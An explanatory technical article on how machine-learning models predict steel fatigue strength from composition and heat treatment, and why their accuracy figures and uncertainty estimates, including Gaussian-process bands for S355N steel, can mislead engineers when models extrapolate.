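# Uncertainty estimates and trust in data-driven engineering predictions: the case of steel fatigue strength

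## Fatigue strength, predictions and their uncertainty

Fatigue is the cracking of a material under repeated loading, often at stresses far below those it could withstand in a single loading. It is one of the most common ways steel parts fail in service. Designers of axles, gears and springs therefore need to know a steel's fatigue strength, the cyclic stress it withstands for a stated number of load cycles, often ten million. Measuring it takes many specimens, and testing each one at low stress takes days of machine time. Machine-learning models offer a faster alternative by predicting a steel's fatigue strength from its chemical composition and heat treatment. Most of these models return a single number, but engineers also need to know how far off it may be. Estimating that error is a separate problem with its own methods and sources of error.

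### How repeated loading breaks steel

A steel bar that breaks under a steady pull of 1,000 megapascals (MPa, newtons per square millimetre) will hold a steady pull of 600 MPa, but it will usually break eventually if the load alternates between a pull and a push of 600 MPa. Damage starts where stress concentrates, at a scratch, a sharp corner, or an inclusion (a small non-metallic particle left over from steelmaking). There the metal slips slightly along planes inside its crystals in every cycle, and because the slip does not fully reverse, a microscopic crack forms. Each further cycle lengthens the crack a little, until the remaining metal can no longer carry the load and the part snaps, typically with no visible bending or stretching beforehand.

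To measure fatigue, a laboratory repeatedly loads a smooth specimen at a fixed stress amplitude (half the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle) and counts the cycles until it breaks. Testing more specimens at other amplitudes gives the S-N curve, which relates stress amplitude, S, to the number of cycles until failure, N. Much of the data behind today's steel models comes from a Japanese national testing programme that began in 1975. *Basic Fatigue Properties of JIS Steels for Machine Structural Use* (Nishijima, 1993) describes its main test, in which a polished round bar, 8 mm thick, rotates under a bending load at 50 turns per second, so that every point on its surface passes from tension to compression and back with each turn. Each curve used 18 specimens on average. The programme tested at least two specimens at each of three to five higher stresses, at which bars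 break, and about three at each of three or more lower stresses, at which many survive.

Nishijima fitted the results with a curve that slopes down as lives grow longer and then turns flat at the fatigue limit, the stress below which specimens seem to last forever. Some steels have no such limit. *Catalogue of NIMS fatigue data sheets* (Furuya, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2019) describes tests at Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) that ran for three years at 100 cycles per second to reach ten billion cycles. In these tests, high-strength steels cracked from the inside and the fatigue limit disappeared. *Mean‐stress sensitivity of an ultrahigh‐strength steel* reports a failure after 25.6 billion cycles. A fatigue strength therefore means little without the number of cycles it refers to.

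Most tests stop much earlier, and a specimen that has not broken by then is called a runout. Its life exceeds the number of cycles tested by an unknown amount, so statisticians call it a right-censored observation. *Modern Statistical Models and Methods for Estimating Fatigue-Life and Fatigue-Strength Distributions* (Meeker, Escobar and colleagues, 2024) analyses a titanium-alloy test in which 28 of the 37 specimens at the lowest stress were runouts, after 30 to 46.5 million cycles. Discarding runouts or counting them as failures makes a material look shorter-lived than it is. Meeker and colleagues find that people still make both mistakes.

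They also point out that nobody observes fatigue strength directly. The experimenter sets the stress and measures how long the specimen lasts. Each specimen can break only once, so the stress at which it would have lasted exactly ten million cycles remains unknown. The "measured" strength of a steel is therefore an estimate from a fitted curve and has its own error. Nishijima's curves describe a failure probability of 50%, so at any stress on the sloping part, about half of all specimens break before the life that the curve gives.

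Nominally identical specimens can have very different fatigue lives. *Analysis of Fatigue Property of the Aviation Gear Steel 15Cr14Co12Mo5Ni2* reports on three specimens given the same heat treatment and tested at the same stress, 203 MPa. One broke after about 554,000 cycles, and the other two had not broken when the test ended at one million. The cause is usually invisible from outside. Nishijima shows the fracture surface of a bar that failed after 346,000 cycles at 400 MPa, with a cluster of inclusions where the crack began. Whether a specimen has a large inclusion near its most heavily stressed surface is a matter of chance. The spread in lives also tends to grow as the stress falls, so it is widest where tests take longest. Differences between furnace batches, which metallurgists call heats, add to the variation. For one chromium-molybdenum steel, Nishijima pooled 303 specimens from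 15 heats and drew three curves through the data, for failure probabilities of 10, 50 and 90%.

### Predicting strength from a recipe

Steelmakers harden many steels by quenching (rapid cooling) and then temper them (reheat them) to make them less brittle. Changing the tempering temperature changes the fatigue strength and, strictly, calls for a new S-N curve. Nobody can test every combination of composition and treatment, so engineers have long used a rule of thumb that the fatigue limit is about half the tensile strength, the stress at which a bar breaks in a single pull. For quenched and tempered carbon and low-alloy steels, Nishijima found a ratio of 0.542 with a standard deviation of 0.023. A steel with a tensile strength of 1,000 MPa would then have a predicted fatigue limit of 542 MPa, with a standard deviation of 23 MPa. The rule is easy to apply and has an error estimate, but it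 requires a tensile test, so the steel must already exist. A model that uses only composition and heat treatment can make a prediction before the steel is made.

*Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (Boruah, 2026) trains such a model on 437 steels from NIMS, using 25 inputs. Nine give the steel's carbon, silicon, manganese, phosphorus, sulphur, nickel, chromium, copper and molybdenum content. The others describe processing, mainly the temperatures, times and cooling rates of the heat treatment. *Statistical Embeddings for Similarity, Retrieval, and Interpretable Alignment of Numeric Tabular Datasets* (2026) lists the columns of a shared version of the data, which also include how far rolling reduced the ingot and what share of a cross-section consists of inclusions. The model outputs a single fatigue strength, and values in the data range from 225 to 1,190 MPa.

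During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs are close to the measured strengths. For a new recipe, the model then gives a point prediction, a single value with no indication of how far off it may be. It does this for any recipe, even one unlike any in the data.

### Errors, intervals and coverage

To judge point predictions, researchers hold back some of the steels, train on the others and compare predicted with measured strengths. The mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, in MPa. The coefficient of determination, R² or R-squared, is

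R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the measured strength of steel i, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the measured strengths. The formula sets the model's squared errors against those of someone who guesses the average for every steel. A perfect model scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0; anything worse than the constant guess scores below 0. Boruah's model reaches an R² of 0.976 and a mean absolute error of 18.3 MPa, averaged over 50 random divisions of the data.

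R² is higher when the strengths vary widely, even if the model's errors are the same size. Suppose a model's typical (root-mean-square) error is 28 MPa. Among steels whose strengths have a standard deviation of 180 MPa, R² is 1 − (28/180)², or about 0.98. Among steels with a standard deviation of 40 MPa, which is closer to the situation of an engineer choosing between similar candidates, the same errors give 0.51. R² and root-mean-square error are both averages over one test set. *Polymer Genome in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on plastics and other polymers, notes that they provide little information about where else a model applies. They also don't show an engineer how far to trust the prediction for a single steel. *High-Dimensional Materials and Process Optimization using Data-driven Experimental Design* (Ling and colleagues, 2017) found that users of such models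 could not tell a confident prediction from a wild extrapolation.

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Suppose a part will be under a cyclic stress of 450 MPa and the model predicts a fatigue strength of 520 MPa. The steel looks like a sound candidate if the interval runs from 490 to 550 MPa, but it needs a test first if the interval runs from 400 to 640 MPa.

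Coverage is the share of test cases whose measured value falls inside the predicted interval, and it indicates whether the intervals deserve the trust their stated level implies. Of 100 intervals at 90%, about 90 should contain the measured strength. Chance alone typically moves this count by about three in either direction, so 75 would be cause for concern but 87 would not. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

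Calibrated intervals can still be too wide to be useful. For example, a method could remove the weakest 5% and the strongest 5% of the strengths in a dataset and use the remaining range as the interval for every steel. This gives the intended 90% coverage, but the interval may span hundreds of megapascals and is the same for a soft carbon steel as for a spring steel. Researchers therefore report the average interval width alongside the coverage. Of two methods with equal coverage, the one with narrower intervals is more useful.

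Average coverage can also hide poor coverage within a group of steels. Marginal coverage is the share of all test cases that fall inside their prediction intervals, and conditional coverage is the same share within one group, such as the strongest steels. If 90 of 100 test steels fall inside their intervals, and eight of the ten misses are among the 25 strongest, marginal coverage is 90% but coverage for the strongest steels is 68%.

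### Two kinds of uncertainty

An interval may be wide because the steel itself is variable or because the model had too little training data, and the remedies differ. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that remains for the same recorded inputs, however many training examples one adds. For example, Nishijima found that fatigue strength, relative to hardness, began to drop once the largest inclusions at the crack origins exceeded about 45 micrometres. The routine inspection figure, the share of a cross-section that inclusions occupy, showed no correlation with it. A model that receives the area share but not the size cannot distinguish two heats with the same recipe when only one contains large inclusions, and training it on more heats recorded in the same way would not help.

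This part, which textbooks often call irreducible, is so only for a given set of inputs and type of model. Measuring more features can reduce it, according to *JUCAL* (2026), and a richer model may explain what a simpler one treats as noise, a point that *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) traces to engineering reliability research. If laboratories recorded the size of the largest inclusions for every heat, some of the unexplained scatter would become predictable.

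Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data or the wrong model. If a training set holds two hundred low-alloy steels and three spring steels, many models fit those three equally well but disagree about a fourth. More spring steels would narrow the disagreement. One way to estimate this uncertainty is to train many models on random resamples of the data and measure the spread of their predictions. Boruah does this with 100 models and warns that the resulting range excludes aleatoric scatter.

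This kind of uncertainty matters most when a model extrapolates to inputs unlike its training data, rather than interpolating among inputs it was trained on. A model trained on chromium-molybdenum steels tempered at 550 and 650 °C interpolates for the same steels tempered at 600 °C, but extrapolates for a stainless steel with 18% chromium and 8% nickel. Nishijima's data show that extrapolation can fail even for a simple rule that estimates the fatigue limit as a fixed fraction of tensile strength. The ratio from the tempered steels, 0.542, would overstate the fatigue limit of that stainless steel by a tenth, because its actual ratio was 0.492. The same rule would understate the fatigue limit of a stainless steel with 17% chromium and almost no nickel, whose ratio was 0.611.

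Machine-learned models can fail much harder, and the usual random test hides it. Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026), in *SteelAgent*, examine predictions of tensile strength, not fatigue strength. They separate three tasks that a single accuracy figure lumps together: predicting another heat of a familiar grade, predicting an unfamiliar grade, and predicting measurements from a new source. When they held out records at random, so that close relatives of a test steel could stay in the training data, R² was 0.859. When they held out whole families of steel, it fell to 0.113, scarcely better than guessing the average. They also checked 90% prediction intervals:

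| Held out for testing | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 MPa |
| Whole grades | 83.1% | 357 MPa |
| Whole families | 76.1% | 385 MPa |
| Whole sources | 37.6% | 412 MPa |

The test groups differ in size and make-up, so extrapolation may not account for the entire drop. The interval widths are more worrying, because an engineer looking at them alone would have had almost no warning. For steels from an unseen source, the intervals missed the measured value more than six times in ten, yet they were only 9% wider than for random records.

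Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data comes from, although many definitions take for granted that it does. In Young's simplest example, all training data comes from one region, where outcomes are coin flips, while in a second region a hidden yes-or-no fact fixes the outcome. A single observation from the second region reveals that fact, but no number of observations from the first does. Data on one steel can be informative about another because all steels share the same underlying metallurgy. Still, testing a few specimens of a new bearing steel may well reduce uncertainty about it more than adding another hundred S-N curves for carbon steels.

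An engineer deciding whether to use a predicted fatigue strength or to test first needs to know whether the stated uncertainty rises when the model is extrapolating. They also need to know whether they can tell from it if collecting more data would help.

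## The NIMS steels: accurate models that report only a number

Several teams have trained models on the 437 NIMS steels, and the better models predict fatigue strength to within a few per cent on average. Boruah reviewed four earlier studies of the dataset and found that all reported average accuracy but no uncertainty for individual predictions. Without that uncertainty, an engineer with a new steel has to judge a prediction from the data behind it and how the researchers tested the model.

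### What the dataset contains

Kookalani, Ozturk and colleagues, in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Predicting the Fatigue Strength of Steel*, count 371 carbon and low-alloy steels, 48 carburizing steels and 18 spring steels. Carburizing means heating a low-carbon steel in a carbon-rich atmosphere so that its surface absorbs carbon and can be made very hard. Many entries repeat a grade from a different batch or with a different heat treatment.

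All the strengths come from rotating-bending tests at room temperature and refer to ten million cycles. According to Furuya and colleagues, rotating bending gives higher strengths than push-pull loading, especially in softer steels. A model trained on these data would therefore tend to overstate the strength of a part under push-pull loading. One institute did all the testing, with the same types of machine and specimens machined in the same way. This keeps the scatter low, but the data cannot show how results differ between laboratories.

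The NIMS data cover some kinds of steel better than others. *Prediction of the Fatigue Strength of Steel Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists the minimum, maximum and mean of every input. Carbon ranges from 0.17 to 0.63%, while chromium reaches 1.17% and molybdenum 0.24%. Silicon reaches 2.05% but averages only 0.30%, because few of the steels contain much of it. Fatigue strength averages 553 MPa, less than half the maximum of 1,190 MPa, and Boruah describes the high-strength end as sparse. NIMS has also tested a bearing steel with 1.0% carbon and tool steels with 5 and 12% chromium, all of which lie outside these ranges.

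Some inputs vary much less than their ranges suggest. Carburizing temperature, for example, effectively records only whether a steel was carburized. It has a minimum of 30 °C, a maximum of 930 °C and a mean of 128.9 °C. With 48 carburizing steels, these figures fit only if all 48 were carburized at 930 °C and the other 389 entries carry 30 °C as a placeholder for "not carburized".

### Trees, forests and boosting

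Most of the accurate models for these steels consist of decision trees. A decision tree sorts steels by yes-or-no questions about their inputs, such as whether the carbon content is above 0.35%. It predicts that a new steel will have the average strength of the training steels in the same group. During training, the algorithm picks the question that leaves the smallest squared errors, then does the same within each of the two groups.

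Suppose four steels have carbon contents of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5% and fatigue strengths of 400, 450, 520 and 600 MPa. The best first split is at 0.35%, which gives groups with average strengths of 425 and 560 MPa. Two more splits, at 0.25 and 0.45%, put each steel in a group of its own. The tree is then fully grown and reproduces all four strengths exactly.

A single tree fits the noise in its training data. A random forest reduces this problem by training many trees on random resamples of the data and averaging their predictions. Gradient boosting adds small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain. In the example, it would start from the average strength, 492.5 MPa. A first tree with one split would give a correction of −67.5 MPa below 0.35% carbon and +67.5 MPa above it. The algorithm applies only a fraction of each correction, so at 5% the first step would move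 the predictions by 3.4 MPa. Boruah's model uses 200 trees and applies 5% of each correction.

### How accurate the models are

An early study of this dataset compared twelve modelling methods in 2014. A polynomial in the inputs was among the best, with an R² of 0.98. The team used a leave-one-out test, which trains a model on 436 steels, predicts the remaining one, and repeats this for every steel.

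Liu and colleagues examined how much the heat treatment adds. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. With composition alone, gradient boosting reached an R² of 0.92 and an average error of 8.2%. With heat treatment included, R² rose to 0.98 and the average error fell to 3.1%. They then cut 41 candidate inputs to four:

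- tempering temperature
- molybdenum content
- the share of a cross-section taken up by inclusions that working the steel had deformed
- mean electronegativity, a measure of how strongly the steel's atoms attract electrons

The final model was trained on 80% of the steels and had an average error of 2.6% on the other 20%, again with an R² of 0.98. Its error on the training steels was only 0.7%, which shows why researchers don't judge a model by its fit to the data it was trained on. Liu and colleagues appear to have used all 437 steels, including the test steels, to choose the four inputs, so the test result may make the model look slightly more accurate than it is.

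Kookalani and colleagues compared three tree-based methods using ten-fold cross-validation. CatBoost, a version of gradient boosting, performed best, with an R² of 0.952 and a root-mean-square error of about 32 MPa. A single decision tree reached an R² of 0.896.

*Prediction of Rotating-Bending Fatigue Strength in Steel at 10⁷ Cycles*, by Flayyih, Ogaili and colleagues, reports much higher accuracy. Their gradient-boosting model has an R² of 0.9984, a root-mean-square error of 3.5 MPa and an average error of 1.07%. The two error figures are hard to reconcile, because 1.07% is about 6 MPa for a steel of average strength, and an average error cannot exceed the root-mean-square error. Both can be correct only if the largest percentage errors are on the weakest steels. Boruah, with the same type of model and data, had an average error of 18.3 MPa. Flayyih and colleagues limit their findings to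 rotating bending at ten million cycles and call for more experiments before anyone applies them more widely.

### What a random test measures

Tests of this kind hold out steels without regard to family, so they measure how well a model predicts one more steel from the same collection. NIMS sampled more than two heats of each grade and, in the early data sheets, more than ten, so most test steels closely resemble some in the training data. *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Materials Science* (2020) calls this the twin problem and warns that errors for such steels will be much lower than for steels less like the training data. The pattern is common in materials research because scientists tend to measure many small variations on a few successful materials, as *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a software company's paper, points out.

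Boruah searched the dataset for duplicates and near-duplicates, found none, and concluded that the accuracy was real. It does seem real for steels from the same families, but the search does not rule out closely related steels in the dataset. Boruah counted two steels as near-duplicates only if the distance between them was less than 5% of the median distance from a steel to its nearest neighbour. That median is 0.32. If Boruah scaled every input to a standard deviation of one, as for the models, two steels picked at random would typically be about 7 units apart, some twenty times the median distance to a nearest neighbour.

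*Can machine learning identify the next high-temperature superconductor?* (Meredig, Antono and colleagues, 2018) measured how much a model's accuracy depends on having training examples similar to the test cases, using steel fatigue data as one of its benchmarks. An algorithm sorted the steels into clusters with similar inputs. The researchers held out one cluster at a time, and repeated the test with two to ten clusters. The table gives the median correlation between predicted and measured strength, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relationship.

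| Model | Random cross-validation | Whole cluster held out |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Linear (ridge) regression | 0.98 | −0.41 |
| Strength of the most similar training steel | 0.96 | 0.05 |

The model in the bottom row looks up the most similar steel in the training data and copies its strength. It learns nothing about metallurgy but scores 0.96 in the random test, so a high score in that test is weak evidence that a model has captured anything that carries over to a new kind of steel. The results with held-out clusters varied a good deal with the number of clusters, so the exact values deserve less weight than the size of the drop. Holding out a group also does not guarantee a hard test. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2025) finds that most tests meant to measure extrapolation in materials science actually measure interpolation,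 so even a good score in one of them would not prove that a model works for new kinds of steel.

R² can also hide large errors in a small group. Suppose a model has a root-mean-square error of 25 MPa on 419 of the steels but is off by 100 MPa on each of the 18 spring steels. If the strengths have a standard deviation of 180 MPa, R² is 0.97, compared with 0.98 if the model had predicted the spring steels as well as the others. Few readers would notice the difference, and a random test set of 87 steels would contain only three or four spring steels.

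### Why the output carries no warning

The four invented steels show what happens outside the data. A straight line fitted to them has the equation

strength = 258 + 670 × carbon content

with strength in MPa and carbon in per cent. It misses no steel by more than 9 MPa and has an R² of 0.99. The fully grown tree fits even better, with no error at all. Now ask both for the strength of a steel with 0.9% carbon. The line gives 861 MPa. The tree gives 600 MPa, because 0.9 is above its last split at 0.45% and the only training steel in that group has a strength of 600 MPa. The two models agree closely wherever there are data and differ by 261 MPa where there are none. The four data points cannot show which is nearer the truth.

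The tree also returns 600 MPa for a steel with 0.5% carbon, which is in the training data, so someone who sees only the output can't tell the two cases apart. Forests and boosted trees behave similarly, because raising an input beyond its highest split doesn't change the prediction.

The line looks safer here because its prediction of 861 MPa is well above every strength in the data, which might make a careful engineer suspicious. With many inputs, this clue often disappears. An unusually high carbon content might add 200 MPa to a linear prediction while an unusually high tempering temperature subtracts 200 MPa, leaving an ordinary prediction of 520 MPa for a very unusual steel. Any model of this kind predicts the same strength for many different recipes, some close to the training data and some far from it, so an engineer can't judge that distance from the predicted strength alone.

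Karamov and Karamov (2026), in *Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels Using Machine Learning*, found that a model's accuracy on familiar steels can be a poor guide to its accuracy on a new one. They trained seven models on 703 small indentations in three steels to predict hardness at high load from a single shallow indentation. A random forest and a form of gradient boosting did best on the development data but worst on a fourth steel held out of training, with average errors of 10.2 and 8.5%. Linear regression and three of the four neural networks had errors between 3.7 and 4.8% on that steel. One unseen steel is too little for a general ranking, and in the cluster test by Meredig and colleagues the random forest did better than the linear model, so an engineer can't rely on either type of model to extrapolate well.

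### The average error as an error bar

A defender of point predictions might argue that engineers can use the test error as the missing uncertainty estimate. If a model is off by 18 MPa on average, an engineer can attach that figure to every prediction.

For a steel that resembles the test steels, the average error of 18.3 MPa is a reasonable starting point, but individual errors can be larger. If errors follow a bell curve, about 90% of them fall within ±38 MPa. The larger problem is that errors are bigger for the strongest steels. When Boruah divided the test steels into quarters by predicted strength, the errors had a standard deviation of 40.9 MPa in the strongest quarter and 15.7 MPa across the other three. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the 90% range is about ±67 MPa for the strongest quarter and ±26 MPa for the rest. A single range of ±38 MPa is therefore too wide for most of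 the steels and too narrow for the strongest, which designers choose when loads are high. Boruah then compared ways of building intervals that allow for this difference.

For a steel outside the dataset, the average error lacks even this limited meaning, because it is calculated only from errors on steels from the same families and the same laboratory.

### Checking the range of each input

Engineers can also compare each input with the minimum and maximum in the training data. This easy check catches obvious cases, including the invented steel with 0.9% carbon and the real bearing steel with 1.0%. It misses differences in any variable that is not an input. The NIMS tool steels, for example, contain vanadium, which is not among the 25 inputs.

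Combinations of inputs are a bigger problem. Among the grades NIMS has tested, the silicon-rich ones are spring steels with up to about 2% silicon, and the most nickel-rich low-alloy steel has about 2.7% nickel. A recipe with 2% silicon and 2.7% nickel passes the check on both elements, although no low-alloy grade in the NIMS catalogue resembles it. Most combinations of the 25 inputs are like this. If each input is split into a low and a high half, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations of halves. The 437 steels can occupy at most 437 of them, fewer than one in 75,000. They probably occupy far fewer, since many inputs rise and fall together. For instance, Kookalani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between tempering temperature and hardening time.

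Even a single input can have a gap inside its range. A steel carburized at 700 °C passes the check because 700 lies between 30 and 930, but the data contain no carburizing temperatures between those two values. A tree would usually split halfway, at 480 °C, and then treat 700 °C exactly like 930 °C.

Better checks consider all inputs together. One option is to draw the tightest convex boundary around the training data, called the convex hull, and flag anything outside it. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, point out that the hull can enclose large empty regions, such as the middle of a ring of data. They prefer kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every training example and adds the bumps up, so the total is high where data are plentiful and low where they are scarce. In their tests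 on several materials datasets, examples at low density generally had larger errors and less reliable uncertainty estimates. The user still has to choose the density below which to distrust a prediction. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique definition of where a model applies, and they set their thresholds by the size of error they are willing to accept. A model that reports only a strength does not supply the density, so the user also has to calculate it from the inputs.

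### Explaining the prediction

Kookalani and colleagues argue that explanations foster trust in a model and make it more suitable for safety-critical uses. Like Liu and colleagues, they use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs:

prediction = average prediction + sum of the contributions of all inputs

Such explanations are useful for finding mistakes. Boruah deleted a column of serial numbers from the spreadsheet. If the column had stayed in and the model had relied on it, SHAP would have exposed the problem. Boruah's analysis ranks chromium and tempering temperature highest, which makes metallurgical sense.

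But an explanation describes how the model arrived at its prediction, and it can do that equally well when the prediction is bad. In the invented example, the tree's average prediction is 492.5 MPa. It predicts 600 MPa for both the familiar steel with 0.5% carbon and the unfamiliar one with 0.9%, so both get the same explanation, that carbon contributes +107.5 MPa.

Accurate models can also have conflicting explanations. Liu and colleagues kept the share of deformed inclusions as one of their four key inputs, but Kookalani and colleagues found that it contributed very little and suggested that future models might drop some of the inclusion inputs. When inputs are strongly correlated, a model can be about equally accurate using either one, and an importance ranking may favor the wrong one. The 2014 team already suspected that this affected the high ranking of tempering temperature. Steelmakers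 temper carburized steels at much lower temperatures than the others, so the ranking partly reflects whether a steel was carburized.

The limits of these explanations matter most when they are used as design advice. Liu and colleagues recommend adding molybdenum to raise fatigue strength, because their SHAP values show a positive effect above 0.15%. They add that too much may harm the steel, but they cannot tell from their data how much is too much, since no steel in the dataset contains more than 0.24%. Their model would still predict a strength for a steel with 0.5% molybdenum, and SHAP would still divide that prediction among the four inputs.

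## S355N steel: predicting at stresses below the tested range

A Gaussian process returns a mean and a variance for every input, so unlike a point prediction, it can in principle indicate when it is extrapolating. In *Monotonic Gaussian process for physics-constrained machine learning with materials science applications*, Tran, Maupin and Rodgers (2022) trained such a model on high-stress fatigue tests of S355N, a structural steel, and used it to predict lives at lower stresses, where each test takes much longer. The only input is the stress amplitude and the output is the logarithm of the fatigue life, so the predictions outside the tested range are easy to follow.

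### How a Gaussian process calculates its uncertainty

A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs. Its covariance function expresses how similar two inputs are. Tran and colleagues use the squared exponential, which for a single input is

k(x, x′) = η² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ρ²)

Here η is the assumed standard deviation of the output before any data are used, and ρ, the length scale, controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. σ is the standard deviation of the scatter between repeated measurements. The software usually picks the three values that make the training data most probable.

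To predict the output at a new input, the model needs its similarity to every training point (the list **k**) and the similarities of the training points to one another (the table **K**). With **y** for the measured outputs, m for the output assumed beforehand and **I** for the identity matrix, the predictions are

mean = m + **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹(**y** − m)

variance = η² − **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**k**

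The mean starts at m and moves towards the measurements, most strongly towards those at similar inputs. The variance starts at η² and shrinks by the amount the data explain.

In an invented example, the only training point is a specimen that breaks after 20,000 cycles at 500 MPa. The model works with base-10 logarithms of life, so one unit, called a decade, is a factor of ten. Before any data, its prediction is 100,000 cycles with a standard deviation of one decade (η = 1). The length scale is 50 MPa and the scatter σ is 0.1 decades. At a stress 50 MPa away from the training point, the similarity is exp(−0.5), or 0.607. The variance is then 1 − 0.607²/1.01 = 0.64, which gives a standard deviation of 0.80 decades.

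| Distance from the tested stress | Similarity | Predicted life (cycles) | Standard deviation (decades) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MPa | 1.00 | 20,300 | 0.10 |
| 25 MPa | 0.88 | 24,500 | 0.48 |
| 50 MPa | 0.61 | 38,000 | 0.80 |
| 100 MPa | 0.14 | 80,600 | 0.99 |
| 150 MPa | 0.01 | 98,200 | 1.00 |

The uncertainty rises quickly and then levels off at one decade, the value assumed beforehand. At 150 MPa from the data, the similarity is almost zero, so the model subtracts almost nothing from η² and would give the same uncertainty at any greater distance. The upper limit on the reported uncertainty is therefore assumed, or estimated from the region where there are data, and does not measure how wrong the model is elsewhere.

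The predicted life also returns to its starting value both below and above the tested range. The model predicts 80,600 cycles at 400 MPa, which is plausible, but it predicts the same life at 600 MPa, four times the life measured at 500 MPa. The equations do not require life to fall as stress rises.

The measured lives **y** do not appear in the variance formula and affect the width of the band only through the choice of η, ρ and σ. Two datasets with the same stresses and settings therefore have bands of the same width, even if only one follows a smooth curve. The formula describes uncertainty about the underlying curve, so a prediction for the life of a new specimen must also include the scatter variance σ². According to Boruah, Gaussian processes usually assume the same scatter everywhere, which may not match the property being predicted. It does not match fatigue life, whose scatter tends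 to grow as the stress falls.

### Twelve tests at high stress, thirteen at low stress

The 12 training specimens of S355N broke at stresses between 469 and 674 MPa, after 2,908 to 66,200 cycles. The 13 test specimens broke at lower stresses, between 335 and 427 MPa, and all lasted longer than any training specimen, from 77,730 to 1,528,487 cycles. Nine of the training stresses lie between 469 and 507 MPa, where scatter partly hides the trend toward longer life at lower stress. For example, the specimen at 475 MPa lasted 14,200 cycles longer than the one at 469 MPa.

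Tran and colleagues report that the ordinary Gaussian process gave erratic predictions outside the training range, and even between training points, and tended to underestimate the test lives. Its root-mean-square error was 183.3, compared with 2.04 for a second version constrained to predict shorter lives at higher stresses. They state no units, but an error of two cycles would be impossibly small, so the figures must refer to the logarithm of life. On that scale, an error of 183 is too large to have any physical meaning. If they used natural logarithms, an error of 2.04 means that the second version's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 8.

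Two simple calculations with the published data put these errors in perspective. The first guesses the training specimens' average log life for every test specimen. The second uses the standard S-N equation that Tran and colleagues quote,

log N = A − B log S

where S is the stress amplitude and N the life. A least-squares fit to the 12 training points gives B = 8.0.

| Method | Error in natural log of life | Typical factor |
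|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian process | 183.3 | meaningless |
| Average of the training lives | 2.88 | 18 |
| Gaussian process with falling life | 2.04 | 8 |
| Straight line in log S and log N | 0.47 | 1.6 |

The constrained process did much better than the ordinary one but much worse than a straight line with two coefficients. If the published errors are in base-10 logarithms, the constrained process also did worse than the constant guess. The line had an advantage because decades of fatigue testing support its shape. Down to 345 MPa, its predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the measured lives. The three specimens at 342 and 335 MPa lasted about 2.5 times as long as it predicted, perhaps because the S-N curve was starting to flatten towards a fatigue limit, which no fit to the 12 high-stress tests could have revealed.

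Tran and colleagues draw bands of one standard deviation on either side of each curve. Calibrated bands of this kind would contain about nine of the 13 measured lives, but they do not report how many theirs contain. Where the ordinary process was off by a hundred units or more, its band either missed the measurement or was too wide to be useful. For comparison, the straight line's 90% prediction interval contains 11 of the 13 test lives and narrowly misses the other two. The interval widens from a factor of 1.8 either way in the middle of the training data to a factor of 2.5 at 335 MPa, because a small error in the slope has a larger effect farther from the middle of the data.

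### What the physical constraint adds

To make predicted life fall as stress rises, Tran and colleagues chose extra stress values, called inducing points, at which they constrained the slope of the curve. The slope of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so similar equations can relate slopes to lives. At each inducing point, a steep function assigns a value near 1 to a downward slope and near 0 to an upward one, which makes curves that rise at these points very improbable.

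The constraint helps most when data are few and noisy, as in the S355N tests. Its effect fades with distance, as the influence of any data point does. The predicted curve began to lose its downward trend below about 375 MPa and had lost it below about 350 MPa. Four of the 13 specimens were tested below about 350 MPa, including the three with the longest lives.

The constrained model's bands were much narrower, both inside and outside the training range. Tran and colleagues explain that the inducing points act like additional training data. But nobody took measurements at those points, so the extra confidence comes entirely from the assumption. In their simulation of grain growth in metals, the constrained model's bands were also much narrower, even though the two models made almost the same predictions and the constrained one was slightly less accurate (R² of 0.966 instead of 0.973). An engineer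 comparing the two plots could easily mistake the narrower bands for a sign of a better model.

For most fatigue data, it is safe to assume that life falls as stress rises. Equally safe rules for a steel's composition are harder to find. For example, more carbon makes a quenched steel harder, but fatigue strength rises with hardness only up to a point, because inclusions start to matter. A rule that holds only within the training range could therefore produce wrong predictions with narrow uncertainty bands outside that range.

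### Holding out whole groups and extreme values

This test is small, with only one steel and one input. Larger studies hold out entire groups of materials, as in the cluster test by Meredig and colleagues, or all materials with extreme property values. Holding out a group tests a model on unfamiliar inputs, while holding out extreme values tests it on materials whose strength, for example, is unusual but whose inputs may be fairly ordinary.

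Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns*, held the highest 5% of values out of training in several datasets, including the yield strengths of 312 steels (the stress at which permanent deformation begins). CrabNet, a neural network that predicts properties from composition, had an average error of 52 MPa on steels within the training range and 740 MPa on the strongest ones. Their method, which starts from a known material and predicts how the property changes with the difference in composition, was less accurate than CrabNet on steels within the training range. It was more accurate on the strongest, although its error of 591 MPa is still too large for design. Two thirds of the steels it ranked highest were among the strongest in the test, compared with none for CrabNet and the two other methods.

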